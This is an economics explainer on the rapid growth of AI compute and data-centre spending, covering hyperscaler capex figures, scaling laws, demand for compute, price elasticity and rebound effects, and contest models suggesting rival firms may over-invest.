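# Growth in AI compute and data centres from uncoordinated race incentives

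## What is being built, by whom, and how fast

Companies train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models on specialised chips, which they house by the hundred thousand in data centres, large buildings with heavy power and cooling equipment. "Compute" means the computing power these chips provide and, by extension, the chips themselves. The world's stock of compute and spending on it have both multiplied since 2023. The five largest builders, all American, spent more on chips, buildings and other equipment in their latest quarter of 2026 than in all of 2022.

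No one chose that total. Each company sets its own budget while watching what the others announce, and each government decides separately what to subsidise, permit or restrict. The combined result is now large enough to show in the growth rate of the American economy. Many people call this process a race. Companies clearly watch one another, but it is much harder to tell whether they would have built less without rivals, and whether building less would have been better.

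### From chip to customer

The supply chain begins with chip designers, of which Nvidia is the best known. Google and Amazon also design their own chips, called TPUs and Trainium respectively. TSMC in Taiwan makes the processors, while SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make the fast memory that supplies them with data. Klein (2026), in *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom*, finds that most of the extra spending has gone to these suppliers and to Broadcom, which makes networking and custom chips.

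Data centre owners come next. The largest are the hyperscalers, chiefly Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, estimates that these five owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Smaller "neocloud" firms such as CoreWeave and Crusoe also own data centres and rent out the capacity, often to the hyperscalers. All of them depend on utilities and generating companies for electricity. The chain ends with frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which train the most capable models, and the businesses and individuals who pay to use those models.

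Few companies work at only one stage of this chain. Google designs chips, owns data centres, trains models and sells all three. According to Klein, Amazon and Oracle concentrate on selling capacity to others. Anthropic has mostly rented capacity, but the share prospectus that Klein quotes describes plans for its own data-centre infrastructure and deals for dedicated power generation. Rivals also do business with each other, so one developer's rent can help pay for another's next data centre. SpaceXAI, the AI arm of the rocket company SpaceX, owns a site called Colossus 1, and Epoch AI lists Anthropic, a competitor of SpaceXAI, as the user.

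### The money

Capital expenditure (capex) is what a firm spends in a period on long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and power equipment. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, collected capex figures for the five hyperscalers from company filings and forecasts to estimate how much AI will add to economic growth.

| Capex, $ billions | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) |
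|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 53 | 83 | 132 | 200 |
| Alphabet | 31 | 32 | 53 | 91 | 180 |
| Microsoft | 24 | 28 | 44 | 65 | 175 |
| Meta | 31 | 28 | 39 | 72 | 135 |
| Oracle | 5 | 9 | 7 | 21 | 65 |
| Total | 155 | 150 | 226 | 381 | 755 |
| Total as % of US GDP | 0.6 | – | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.4 |

Spending was flat until 2023. It then rose by 51% and then by 69%, and is forecast to rise by a further 98%. Wachter and Wachter compare this spending with the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s, which peaked at about 1.5% of GDP, and conclude that AI investment will far exceed that peak in 2026.

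That comparison relies on the weakest row of the table. Wachter and Wachter caution that the companies report worldwide spending, whereas GDP covers only the United States. Synergy Research, as reported by CIO Dive, places 55% of hyperscale capacity in the United States, and Epoch AI assumes a share of about 70% when it estimates American spending on network equipment. These shares are only a rough guide to where the money goes, but applying them to the 2026 forecast lowers it from 2.4% of GDP to between 1.3% and 1.7%. The boom would then be about as large as the telecoms boom rather than far larger.

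Accounting rules differ too. Some figures include finance leases (long rentals that accountants treat much like purchases), while others count only cash payments. Microsoft's entries up to 2025 follow a financial year that ends in June, so the second half of 2025 is missing from its row. The totals also include spending unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, ordinary offices and older cloud services. The $150bn or so of 2022 and 2023 suggests how large this unrelated spending might be, though it already included some spending on AI.

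On the other hand, hyperscaler capex leaves out some AI spending, so it understates the total. Wachter and Wachter estimate that xAI (now SpaceXAI) and four neoclouds spent a further $17bn in 2024 and $38bn in 2025. Hyperscalers' capex also excludes the rent they pay to neoclouds, which they book as an operating cost. None of these problems is nearly large enough to cancel out a fivefold rise in three years, but they do make the second digit of the figures unreliable.

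Capital spending in the third quarter of 2026 ran ahead of the table. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) counts over $210bn for Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, including finance leases, up 84% from a year earlier. Their combined guidance for the full year is $720–740bn, compared with $690bn for the same four companies in the table. Microsoft cut its own guidance by $5bn, citing late delivery of capacity by outside suppliers. PYMNTS Intelligence's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* adds Oracle and counts purchases of property and equipment. Its total is $230.4bn, up 118% from $105.8bn a year earlier. Klein includes SpaceX as a sixth firm and puts the annual rate at $1 trillion.

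National accounts record what firms invest inside the United States, so they can be used to check the headline capex figures. Klein adds up business spending on computers, telecoms equipment and the shells of data centres, and gets 2.5% of US GDP for the third quarter of 2026, against an average of 1.3% from 2009 to 2024. The excess of 1.2 points is a crude measure of the boom. Juniewicz (2026), in *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP*, tries to isolate AI more carefully by counting only the computer spending above its pre-2023 trend and adding data-centre construction and an estimate for network equipment. This gives about 0.8% for the first quarter. Both methods give a smaller number than headline capex.

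The contribution to economic growth is even smaller, because so much of the equipment is imported. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) shows real GDP growing at an annual rate of 4.3%, with investment among the main contributors and imports rising. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) compares investment in computers and software with imports of computers and semiconductors, and finds that the imports subtracted about as much from growth as the investment added. That comparison leaves out the construction of data centres and power stations, where more of the work is domestic.

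### The machines

Epoch AI compares different AI chips by converting them to H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the maximum speed of an Nvidia H100, a chip that was standard early in the boom. Manufacturers had sold 20.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* (2026). No one publishes a full inventory of where they are, so Epoch AI works from satellite images, permits and company statements. By September 2026, it had located an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute at 86 sites, according to its *AI data centers*.

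The largest sites are easier to track than the total. Colossus 1 was the largest in September 2024, with about 100,000 H100-equivalents. By late May 2026, Meta's Prometheus site had about 760,000, which means the record had doubled every seven months over that period. Epoch AI's dated estimates also show the lead changing hands six times in eleven months among sites belonging to Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. This pattern may reflect a race, but it could also arise if the companies ignored one another and each built as fast as suppliers allowed.

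Electric power is the other common measure. IT power is the most power a site's computing hardware can draw; cooling and other losses add roughly 20 to 40% at peak. The table combines the power estimates in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) with the institute's list of owners and users. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average.

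| Site | Owner | Users | IT power, Nov 2026 (MW) | Planned IT power (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | Amazon | Anthropic | 1,037 | 1,925 (2028) |
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor (a coding tool) | 946 | 1,531 (2027) |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | OpenAI | 824 | below 1,531 |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | below 824 | 2,263 (2028) |
| Stargate New Mexico | Oracle | OpenAI | below 824 | 1,750 (2028) |
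| Hyperion | Meta | Meta | below 824 | 1,632 (2028) |

The order of the top three is uncertain. Epoch AI expects about 80% of its power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, and New Carlisle and Colossus 2 differ by much less than that. The planned figures cover only projects where construction has begun, and even those can be delayed. China's sites appear to be far smaller. Epoch AI estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity.

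### Why dollars and capacity grow at different rates

Epoch AI's fitted trend shows the cash capex of the five hyperscalers growing by about 70% a year from mid-2023 to early 2026. The record for power at a single site doubled every ten months, or grew 2.3-fold a year, and the record for computing capacity at a single site grew 3.3-fold a year. The gaps between these rates are only suggestive, because the first covers the spending of five companies and the other two track whichever site was largest at the time. Still, there are good reasons for spending, power and computing capacity to grow at different rates.

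Better chips are the main reason computing capacity has grown faster than hardware cost and power use. In a 2025 study of leading AI supercomputers, Epoch AI found that performance grew 2.5-fold a year while hardware cost and power use each doubled, so a dollar of hardware bought about 25% more computing each year. Chip differences also affect how sites rank. New Carlisle has the most power, but Epoch AI names Colossus 2 as the largest by computing capacity, so Colossus 2 gets more computing from each megawatt.

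*The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve note by Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), describes high-bandwidth memory as an increasingly tight constraint. Samsung and SK Hynix together supply about 70% of the wider memory market. TechInsights' *Hyperscaler Earnings Takeaways Q1 2026* (2026) attributes part of the upward revision in capex plans to memory shortages. When supply cannot expand quickly, some of the extra spending goes to higher prices rather than more machines. Rival companies bidding for the same memory can therefore raise total spending without raising total capacity.

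Capital spending can also come well before the computing it pays for. Alphabet told investors that about 65% of its technical infrastructure spending in the third quarter went on servers and network equipment, which it expects to last six years. The other 35% went on data centres with lives of seven to 40 years, and money spent on a building this year may add no computing until next year or later. Leasing further separates a company's capital spending from the computing it gains. Fitzgerald explains that Meta will put up 20% of the expected $41bn cost of projects in Texas and Louisiana and start paying rent on them in 2028 and 2029. Most of that construction will never appear in Meta's capex. Soto and colleagues warn that, as hyperscalers lease more, the headline figures could increasingly understate what the industry builds.

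### What "race" can mean

People who speak of an AI race may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one often passes for evidence of another.

The mildest claim is that the builders compete, which hardly anyone disputes. They sell to the same customers, recruit the same engineers, and publicly respond to each other's announcements.

A stronger claim is that competition raises the total amount built. Testing it requires estimating how much the same companies would have built with fewer rivals, or with rivals who held back. No one can observe that directly, and a rising total does not show that competition raised it, since a single company facing rapidly growing demand would also expand.

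The strongest claim is that total investment is too high, which depends on the benchmark. Economists usually use "over-investment" to mean spending above the level that would maximise the total gain to society. A shareholder might mean spending that will not earn back its cost, and someone worried about dangerous AI might mean capacity that arrives before anyone can use it safely. Competition can raise investment and leave society better off, as when a second supermarket opens in a town and prices fall. Over-investment can also happen without competition, if a monopolist is too optimistic.

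Writers on the subject give four accounts of the growth, more than one of which may be true. The contest account is that companies are spending to win a prize that only one or a few can take, and that each ignores the losses its spending causes the others. The demand account is that customers want more compute than exists, and companies expect enough profit to justify building it. The credit account is that the main causes are easy finance and shared optimism, which let construction run ahead of the income that must eventually pay for it. The national rivalry account is that governments, above all those of the United States and China, treat compute as a source of power and encourage companies to build more of it than they would by themselves.

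## How research, profit and national power each add to the demand for compute

Researchers want more compute because bigger experiments have produced better models. Firms want it because they can sell it or use it to win customers, and governments want it to avoid depending on others. These motives reinforce each other, since one party's purchase often gives another a reason to buy. More efficient chips and software reduce the compute each task needs, but they can still increase the total used.

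### Research: better results at a predictable price

A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, across a huge collection of text. Researchers call its average prediction error the loss. A scaling law is a measured pattern in how the loss changes with training compute, the amount of text, and the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model).

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. When they divided compute well between model size and data, the loss followed a power law:

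L = (C₀ / C)^0.050

Here L is the loss, C is the training compute, and C₀ is a constant that depends on the text and on how researchers split it into tokens. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.050, or 0.89, an 11% reduction. A second tenfold increase reduces the remaining loss by another 11%. Halving the loss would take 2^20, or about a million, times the compute.

The return on extra compute looked poor, but it was attractive because it was regular. A laboratory could measure the trend on small, cheap runs and estimate the gain from a large one. Kaplan and colleagues also found that a model's shape mattered little. Varying the ratio of its width to its depth by a factor of 40 changed the loss by only a few per cent. A laboratory with money could therefore improve its models by buying more compute, without first finding a better design.

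How to spend the money was less settled. Under Kaplan and colleagues' rule, a laboratory with ten times the compute should make its model 5.5 times larger and train it on 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and concluded that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. One of their three methods fitted this formula:

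L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The term A/N^α is the penalty for a small model, and B/D^β is the penalty for too little training. E is the loss that would remain however large the model and its training data, since nobody can predict text perfectly. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, so a laboratory with a fixed compute budget must trade model size against data. According to Hoffmann and colleagues, the earlier work favoured size partly because it used the same number of training tokens and the same schedule for every model, which made shorter runs look less effective than they could be.

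They tested their rule by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, with the same compute budget as Gopher, which had 280 billion. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, an exam-style test covering 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60.0%, so knowing how to use chips better had brought some of the improvement that more chips would have brought. Chinchilla also took less compute to run.

Later work has disputed some of the details. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, reconstructed part of the original data and challenged the original confidence intervals. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, describes scaling laws as local empirical models whose slopes differ between settings. Scaling laws are a reason to expect some improvement from the next large run, but they do not guarantee that the run will be worth its cost.

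Laboratories now also get better results by spending more each time a model answers a question. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, improved at only about half the observed rate when the cost of running the test was held fixed. The paper also notes that OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run one of its models on ARC-AGI, a puzzle test.

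The need for large amounts of compute draws scientists towards the companies that own it. In the position paper *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Bornstein and Bedi (2026) estimate that training a leading model takes close to 10^27 operations, about 1,700 times Chinchilla's compute budget. They argue that the cost shuts out academics, and report that nearly 70% of people who finished AI PhDs in 2023 took jobs in private industry.

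That share is only a rough guide. Bornstein and Bedi take it from a 2023 article, so it may describe an earlier year's graduates. They also give high pay as a reason for the move, alongside compute, and the figure doesn't show how much each one matters. Still, a scientist whose next experiment needs thousands of chips has few possible employers, and each one who joins a company brings more experiments that need its chips.

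### Profit: three uses for the same chips

A firm can sell capacity directly by renting out chips or by charging customers for each token a model reads or writes. If its data centres are full, it has to turn business away or serve everyone more slowly.

An AI company that buys chips to serve customers can also use them for its own research. The two uses compete for the chips from hour to hour, but a large order is less risky because the company can use any capacity it doesn't sell to train its next model. It may also be able to resell capacity, even to a competitor, as at Colossus 1, which lowers the risk further.

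Finally, a firm may build for customers it does not yet have, because data centres take years to plan and build, and customers can switch providers in weeks. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studied traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers access to models from many companies. The ten leading models of December 2025 handled about 60% of the traffic, and none of them had been on sale in February. A company that releases a popular model without spare capacity may lose the chance to serve new customers before it can build more. *There's not enough AI*, a blog post by the investor Tunguz, cites a report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, expected the company to fall short of demand even after spending $220bn in 2026.

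A data centre may last for decades, but the customers who justified building it may leave within a year. Demirer and colleagues' data on companies using Microsoft's Azure cloud suggest somewhat more stable habits. More than half of the companies used a single model in any given month, and most of the others gave one model over 90% of their use. Winning a customer therefore brings nearly all of that customer's business, though not for any guaranteed length of time.

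### National power: security, growth and independence

Governments care about compute mainly for what it lets a country do. Armed forces and intelligence agencies may want to use AI themselves and keep it from adversaries. Economic ministries hope that AI will raise productivity, and that building data centres will bring jobs and tax revenue in the meantime.

Governments also want to avoid depending on foreign suppliers for compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) points out that data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy and share, but chips are physical goods that a supplier can withhold. A handful of companies also control key steps in making chips. A country that relies on them, or on data centres abroad, could lose access if another government decides to block it. The paper describes governments paying for domestic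 production, restricting exports to competing countries, and subsidising compute for users outside the large technology companies.

These aims can conflict, since buying the cheapest foreign chips may be best for growth but worst for independence. Of the three, independence probably adds the most to the world's total compute for a given amount of useful work, because several countries each build capacity they could have shared through trade.

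Some measures taken for national power do not add compute. Export controls, for example, aim to limit a rival's compute. Bornstein and Bedi argue that American controls pushed Chinese developers, notably DeepSeek, towards methods that need fewer chips.

### How one party's building prompts another's

A research result can raise the profit a firm expects from its next data centre. Demirer and colleagues report that programmers on OpenRouter switched to new versions of Anthropic's Claude soon after each release. When customers switch that fast, a firm can earn revenue from a better model within months, which strengthens the case for funding the next training run.

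Large orders can in turn give researchers more computing for each dollar, because chip designers and manufacturers recover the cost of a new design or factory over more units and can afford to start on the next one sooner. AI models may speed this up. OpenAI reports that its own model helped improve its low-level software, cutting the cost of serving that model by 20%. However, Sastry and colleagues describe a chip supply that responds little to price, so in the short run large orders can raise chip prices instead, as they can for memory.

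A firm's lead can also alarm a foreign government. If its officials believe an American company's models will help the American military, they have a reason to fund a domestic competitor, whatever the company intended. Export controls can strengthen that reason, because a country that has lost access to foreign chips has more to gain from making its own.

Finally, public support can lower costs for firms that come later. When a government pays for a power line or trains electrical engineers for one project, the next project may need to spend less on both. The effect on total compute depends on whether the money pays for something new, because a subsidy for a data centre that a firm would have built anyway only raises the firm's profit.

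### A worked example with three actors

Economists call choices strategic complements when one party doing more makes the others want to do more. Suppose a hypothetical research institute, firm and government each build 10 units of compute for their own reasons, and each adds a quarter of whatever the other two build. Each ends up with 20 units, so together they build 60 instead of 30.

Suppose three actors each want 10 units of compute for their own reasons, and each adds a quarter of a unit for every unit another actor adds. Their own reasons account for 30 units. Each actor then responds to the other two's 20 units by adding 5, which makes 15 more in all. Those 15 lead to another 7.5, and each further round is half the size of the last. The total, T, is therefore 30 + 0.5T, which gives T = 30/(1 − 0.5) = 60.

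If the government loses its own reason to build but still responds to the others, the total falls by 20, to 40, even though that reason was worth only 10. The table compares this case with four others.

| Illustrative case | Institute | Firm | Government | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody responds to anyone | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Each adds a quarter of what the others build | 20 | 20 | 20 | 60 |
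| The government has no reason of its own but still responds | 16 | 16 | 8 | 40 |
| The government builds nothing at all | 13.3 | 13.3 | 0 | 26.7 |
| Each *subtracts* a quarter of what the others build | 6.7 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 20 |

The example also shows why people can agree on the facts but disagree about who is responsible for a boom. The government in the second row wanted 10 units for itself, built 20, and could reduce the total by 33 by leaving altogether.

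The total depends on the response of one quarter, which is a made-up figure. With a response of 0.1 the total would be 37.5, and with 0.4 it would be 150. At 0.5 or above, it would grow without limit. The example also assumes that all actors respond equally and in proportion, that they can always obtain more chips and power, and that their own reasons for building stay the same as the others build. Real actors overlap, since many researchers work for the firms that buy the chips. If an actor lost its motive to build, its existing data centres would remain, so the loss would show up first as fewer new projects.

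The last row of the table covers responses that offset one another. This can happen when rivals bid for the same scarce memory or electricity, because one firm's order raises the price for the rest and some of them buy less. It can also happen when new capacity lowers the price that all owners can charge, when a firm rents from a rival instead of building, or when a competitor falls so far behind that it gives up. If the government in that row lost its own reason to build, it would build nothing, the other two would each expand to 8, and the total would fall by only 4. Both kinds of response probably occur in the real industry, and the balance between them may change as supply tightens or loosens.

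### Cheaper computing and the rebound effect

Demand for chips may rise even if a task needs half as much computing as before. *Position* (2026), a paper on taxing AI output, recounts the nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons's argument that more efficient steam engines made coal power cheaper and so led people to use more of it. Economists call the extra use that follows an efficiency gain the rebound effect. When this outweighs the saving, total consumption rises, which they call backfire or the Jevons paradox.

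Whether total computing rises or falls depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. Suppose software improvements halve both the computing needed for each token and its price. With an elasticity of 0.5, customers use 1.4 times as many tokens and total computing falls by 29%. With an elasticity of 1, they use twice as many and total computing stays the same. With an elasticity of 1.5, they use 2.8 times as many and total computing rises by 41%. Backfire therefore requires an elasticity above 1, provided that prices fall in line with the computing saved.

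#### How fast prices are falling

Estimates differ by more than a factor of ten. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) combines about 21,000 posted prices with benchmark scores to track the price of a token of constant quality. It also reports an estimate by Emberson and Roodman, who tracked the cost of completing tasks.

| Estimate | What it follows | Period | Times cheaper each year |
|---|---|---|---|
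| Zhu | Price per token at constant quality, across the market | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Lowest cost of reaching a given benchmark score | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5 to 10 |
| Emberson and Roodman | Cost of completing tasks | Since 2023 | About 13 |
| Demirer and colleagues | Cheapest model in the class of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model | Two years | About 32 (1,000 over the period) |

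Much of the disagreement arises because the estimates track different prices. The price of the cheapest model that can pass a fixed test may fall very quickly while most customers are buying something else. The estimates also cover different periods, and the fastest falls may have come early. Zhu's rate of 1.7 corresponds to a fall of about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from about 10% to 59%. He finds no fall between January and July 2026. His data do not establish any decline in the price of a completed task, but his series cover only 14 of the 87 models on Emberson and Roodman's cost frontier and so cannot test their result.

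None of these figures directly measures computing saved, because prices also fall when sellers accept smaller margins. Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate the causes by looking at models that any company may run, where competition keeps margins thin, and then removing the effect of cheaper hardware. This left a gain of about threefold each year from better algorithms.

A recent price cut shows how hard it is to tell the causes apart. In July 2026 OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its cheapest current model, by about 80%, three weeks after introducing it. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that the company credited efficiency gains and that cheaper Chinese models had put it under pressure. The 20% saving in serving costs that OpenAI describes is far too small to explain the cut on its own.

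#### Whether use rises enough to cancel the saving

Demirer and colleagues estimate elasticity by comparing companies that sell access to the same model at different prices. Their preferred figure is 1.11, just above the threshold for backfire. But a seller that cuts its price wins customers from other sellers of the same model, which adds nothing to total use. The elasticity for the whole market must be lower, and the researchers conclude that backfire is unlikely in the short run.

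Other estimates are lower still. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, finds that a 10% lower price goes with only 0.5 to 0.7% more use. This compares different models, and the expensive ones tend to be better, so it probably understates how much buyers respond to a price cut. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (2026) collects elasticity estimates for ordinary cloud computing: 1.2 for Amazon's early service in 2013, then 0.63 to 0.94 and about 0.5 in more recent studies. It found no estimate for the matrix multiplication that makes up most AI computing.

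Much of the jump in use of two OpenAI models during a large discount in the summer of 2026 came from customers switching from other models. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that token use rose 5.6-fold for Terra, at a discount of up to 60%, and 13.8-fold for Luna, at up to 90%. At those maximum discounts, customers would have spent about 2.2 times as much on Terra and 1.4 times as much on Luna. But about three quarters of the two models' gain in market share came from other developers, and most of the rest came from other OpenAI models. If customers moved from larger models to Luna, the total computing used for their requests could even have fallen.

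OpenAI's sales figures raise the same problem. Fortune (2026) reports the company's claim that its enterprise revenue grew 32% from June to July, and adds that the growth appears to have come from a larger share of the market. Luna's list price was not cut until 30 July, so the cut can explain very little of the growth. Budgets are a further limit, and Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026) describes companies curbing their use of AI as their bills rise.

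These short-run estimates leave out two ways that efficiency could still raise total computing. Companies may need a year or more to redesign their work around a cheaper tool, a possibility that Demirer and colleagues leave open. Customers may also use the savings to buy more capable models instead of more tokens. In 2025 the average price paid per token on OpenRouter stayed roughly constant while the models people used became more capable. Gundlach and colleagues find that the cost of running the best available models on benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year because newer models were larger and did more reasoning for each answer, even though the cost of any fixed level of performance fell.

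Competition gives frontier developers a particular reason to use efficiency gains to train better models rather than to cut their use of chips. A developer that learns to train last year's model with half the chips could return the other half, but it would then fall behind if its rivals learned the same technique and kept all their chips.

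## The view that rivals build too much

On this view, the industry can build too much even if every company chooses sensibly. For example, it is sensible for a developer to keep all its chips because its rivals keep theirs. Each company keeps spending until another dollar would no longer pay for itself, but part of what that dollar earns is business that a competitor would otherwise have had. The company counts this business as a gain, although it only moves money within the industry and the chips still cost money.

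Defensive spending shows the problem most clearly. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026), an assessment of whether AI is in a financial bubble, describes the hyperscalers' capital spending as partly defensive, because a company that holds back may lose business customers and partnerships with model developers. This spending protects profits the companies already earn. If two cloud companies each spend $50bn to stop the other from taking their customers, and both succeed, they keep the same customers but have spent $100bn between them. Yet either company would have risked losing customers if it alone had held back. The new data centres may still do useful work, but the companies would have built them even if that work were worth much less than $100bn.

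### A contest for a fixed prize

Suppose n equal firms compete for a prize worth V, and each firm's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. A firm responsible for a third of the spending has one chance in three. Everyone pays, whether or not they win. If a firm spends x and its rivals together spend Y, its expected profit is

V·x/(x + Y) − x

Another dollar of spending raises the firm's chance of winning by Y/(x + Y)². The firm stops when that improvement is worth exactly a dollar:

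V·Y/(x + Y)² = 1

Since the firms are equal, they all spend the same amount. The rivals' total is then Y = (n − 1)x, and the equation gives

x = V(n − 1)/n²

Together the n firms spend n times this, or V(n − 1)/n. The table shows the result for a prize of $900bn.

| Firms | Each spends ($bn) | Total spending ($bn) | Expected profit per firm ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 225 | 450 | 225 |
| 3 | 200 | 600 | 100 |
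| 5 | 144 | 720 | 36 |
| 10 | 81 | 810 | 9 |

As more rivals join, each firm spends less because its chance of winning shrinks, but total spending rises towards the value of the prize. Spending here only decides who wins, so society would do best with as little of it as possible. By that standard, almost all of the $450bn is waste, and a third competitor adds another $150bn.

The firms cannot easily agree to spend less. Suppose two of them promise to stop at $100bn each, which gives each an even chance of winning and an expected profit of $350bn. If one secretly doubles its budget, its chance of winning rises to two in three. Its expected profit rises by $50bn to $400bn, while its rival's falls by $150bn to $200bn. Economists call the rival's loss a contest externality, and a firm that cares only about its own profit has no reason to take it into account.

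The firms in the table still expect to make money, because their total spending is always less than the value of the prize. Investment can therefore be far too high for society even when shareholders can expect a profit. The industry as a whole loses money only if firms also overestimate the prize or have bad luck.

The simple contest also doesn't produce the spiral people often associate with a race, in which each firm's spending pushes the others to spend more. With three firms, if the rivals raise their combined spending by $1bn, the remaining firm cuts its own by about $250m, because each dollar now improves its chances by less. With two equal firms, a small change by one has almost no effect on the other. Spending in this model is high from the start and rises when more firms enter or the prize grows. One company's large order could still lead others to build more if they took it as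 a sign that the prize was bigger than they had thought.

### When building makes the prize larger

The assumption that rivals compete for a fixed prize is fairly accurate when a company is defending an existing business, but less accurate when it builds a new data centre, because the new capacity can serve customers nobody could serve before.

Suppose instead that the firms share a prize in proportion to their spending, and that the prize is 20√X, where X is total spending and both are in billions of dollars. Quadrupling total spending doubles the prize. A single owner of the whole industry would stop spending at $100bn, where the next dollar adds a dollar to the prize. The prize would be $200bn and the profit $100bn.

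Three equal rivals go further. When one of them spends another dollar, it receives a third of whatever that dollar adds to the prize, and it also takes a larger share of the prize that was already there. In general, n rivals stop where

(1/n) × (value added by the last dollar) + ((n − 1)/n) × (average value per dollar) = 1

The average dollar adds more than the last one, because the earliest capacity went to the most valuable uses. Here the three rivals spend $278bn, almost 2.8 times what a single owner would spend, and their combined profit falls to $56bn, which is still more than half of the original profit. The extra capacity produces some value, but less than it cost.

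This calculation counts only what the firms earn. Customers usually value a service at more than they pay for it, and other people may benefit too, for instance from a drug discovered with the help of AI. If customers and others gained 67 cents for every dollar the firms earned, $278bn would be the right amount for society. If they gained a dollar for every dollar, the right amount would be $400bn, and the three rivals would be building too little. The figures are invented, but they show that a claim of over-investment needs an estimate of how much of AI's value the builders fail to capture, as well as evidence that they take business from one another.

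Competition does not always raise investment either. A lone firm in the fixed-prize contest could win by spending almost nothing, but a real monopolist has to build before it can sell. In *Power Couple?* (2026), a model of AI growth and renewable energy, a dominant developer has a stronger incentive to expand compute when profits are highly concentrated, because it keeps what the new capacity earns, whereas competitors would drive down the price. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find that competition can either delay or speed up the release of risky AI products, since a firm that waits can learn from its rivals' experiments.

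### Tullock, patent races and stolen business

The economist Gordon Tullock began this line of work in 1967 by arguing that if people can compete for a monopoly, they will spend real resources to get it, and society loses those resources. Textbooks had treated a monopolist's profits as a transfer from customers to owners that left society no poorer. Tullock later wrote down the lottery-like contest derived above.

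Glenn Loury in 1979, and Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz in 1980, studied a similar problem in research, where firms spend money to invent something and the first to succeed wins the patent. Extra spending benefits the public by bringing the invention sooner, but the winner's reward can be far larger than that benefit. Suppose one laboratory will make a discovery in February, and a rival could make it in January by spending more. Society would gain one month's use of the discovery, worth perhaps $5bn, but the rival would gain the whole patent, so it may be willing to pay much more than $5bn to be first.

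Gregory Mankiw and Michael Whinston applied related reasoning to ordinary markets in 1986. A new cloud company might pay $5bn to set up and then earn $10bn above its running costs, with $8bn of that coming from customers it took from rivals. Its owners would make $5bn, but only $2bn of the earnings would come from new business, so society would lose $3bn before counting any benefit to customers. Mankiw and Whinston also found that this result can reverse when a new firm offers something different. If customers value having another kind of AI model to choose from, too few firms may enter rather than too many.

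In later models, firms can watch each other's progress during the race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) describes work by Drew Fudenberg and colleagues and by Christopher Harris and John Vickers on how a leader can pre-empt its rivals, how a follower can leapfrog the leader, and how firms that fall behind become discouraged. Firms may therefore spend the most when they are level and much less once one is clearly ahead. Recent work on AI adds the danger of a disaster that would harm everyone, which *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) treats separately from the contest for the prize.

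### The BIS model of the AI boom

Rungcharoenkitkul's *The AI investment race* (2026) is the most direct attempt to measure over-investment in AI with a contest model. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, published it as a working paper in July.

The model describes firms competing over time for a few dominant positions in a market where the winners take most of the revenue. The Business Times' *AI investment race could turn debt-fuelled boom to bust* explains that investment by the whole industry benefits the public by advancing the technology. But only a handful of firms collect the rewards, so each firm spends partly to push rivals out of the leading positions. Firms can pay for investment with debt or circular financing, in which a supplier funds a customer that then buys the supplier's chips or computing services. Rungcharoenkitkul set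 the model's values using company accounts, including balance sheets, and the disclosed terms of deals.

Under what the paper calls a conservative baseline, the firms invest about 1.5 times the socially efficient amount. Where demand is less elastic, they invest about three times the efficient amount.

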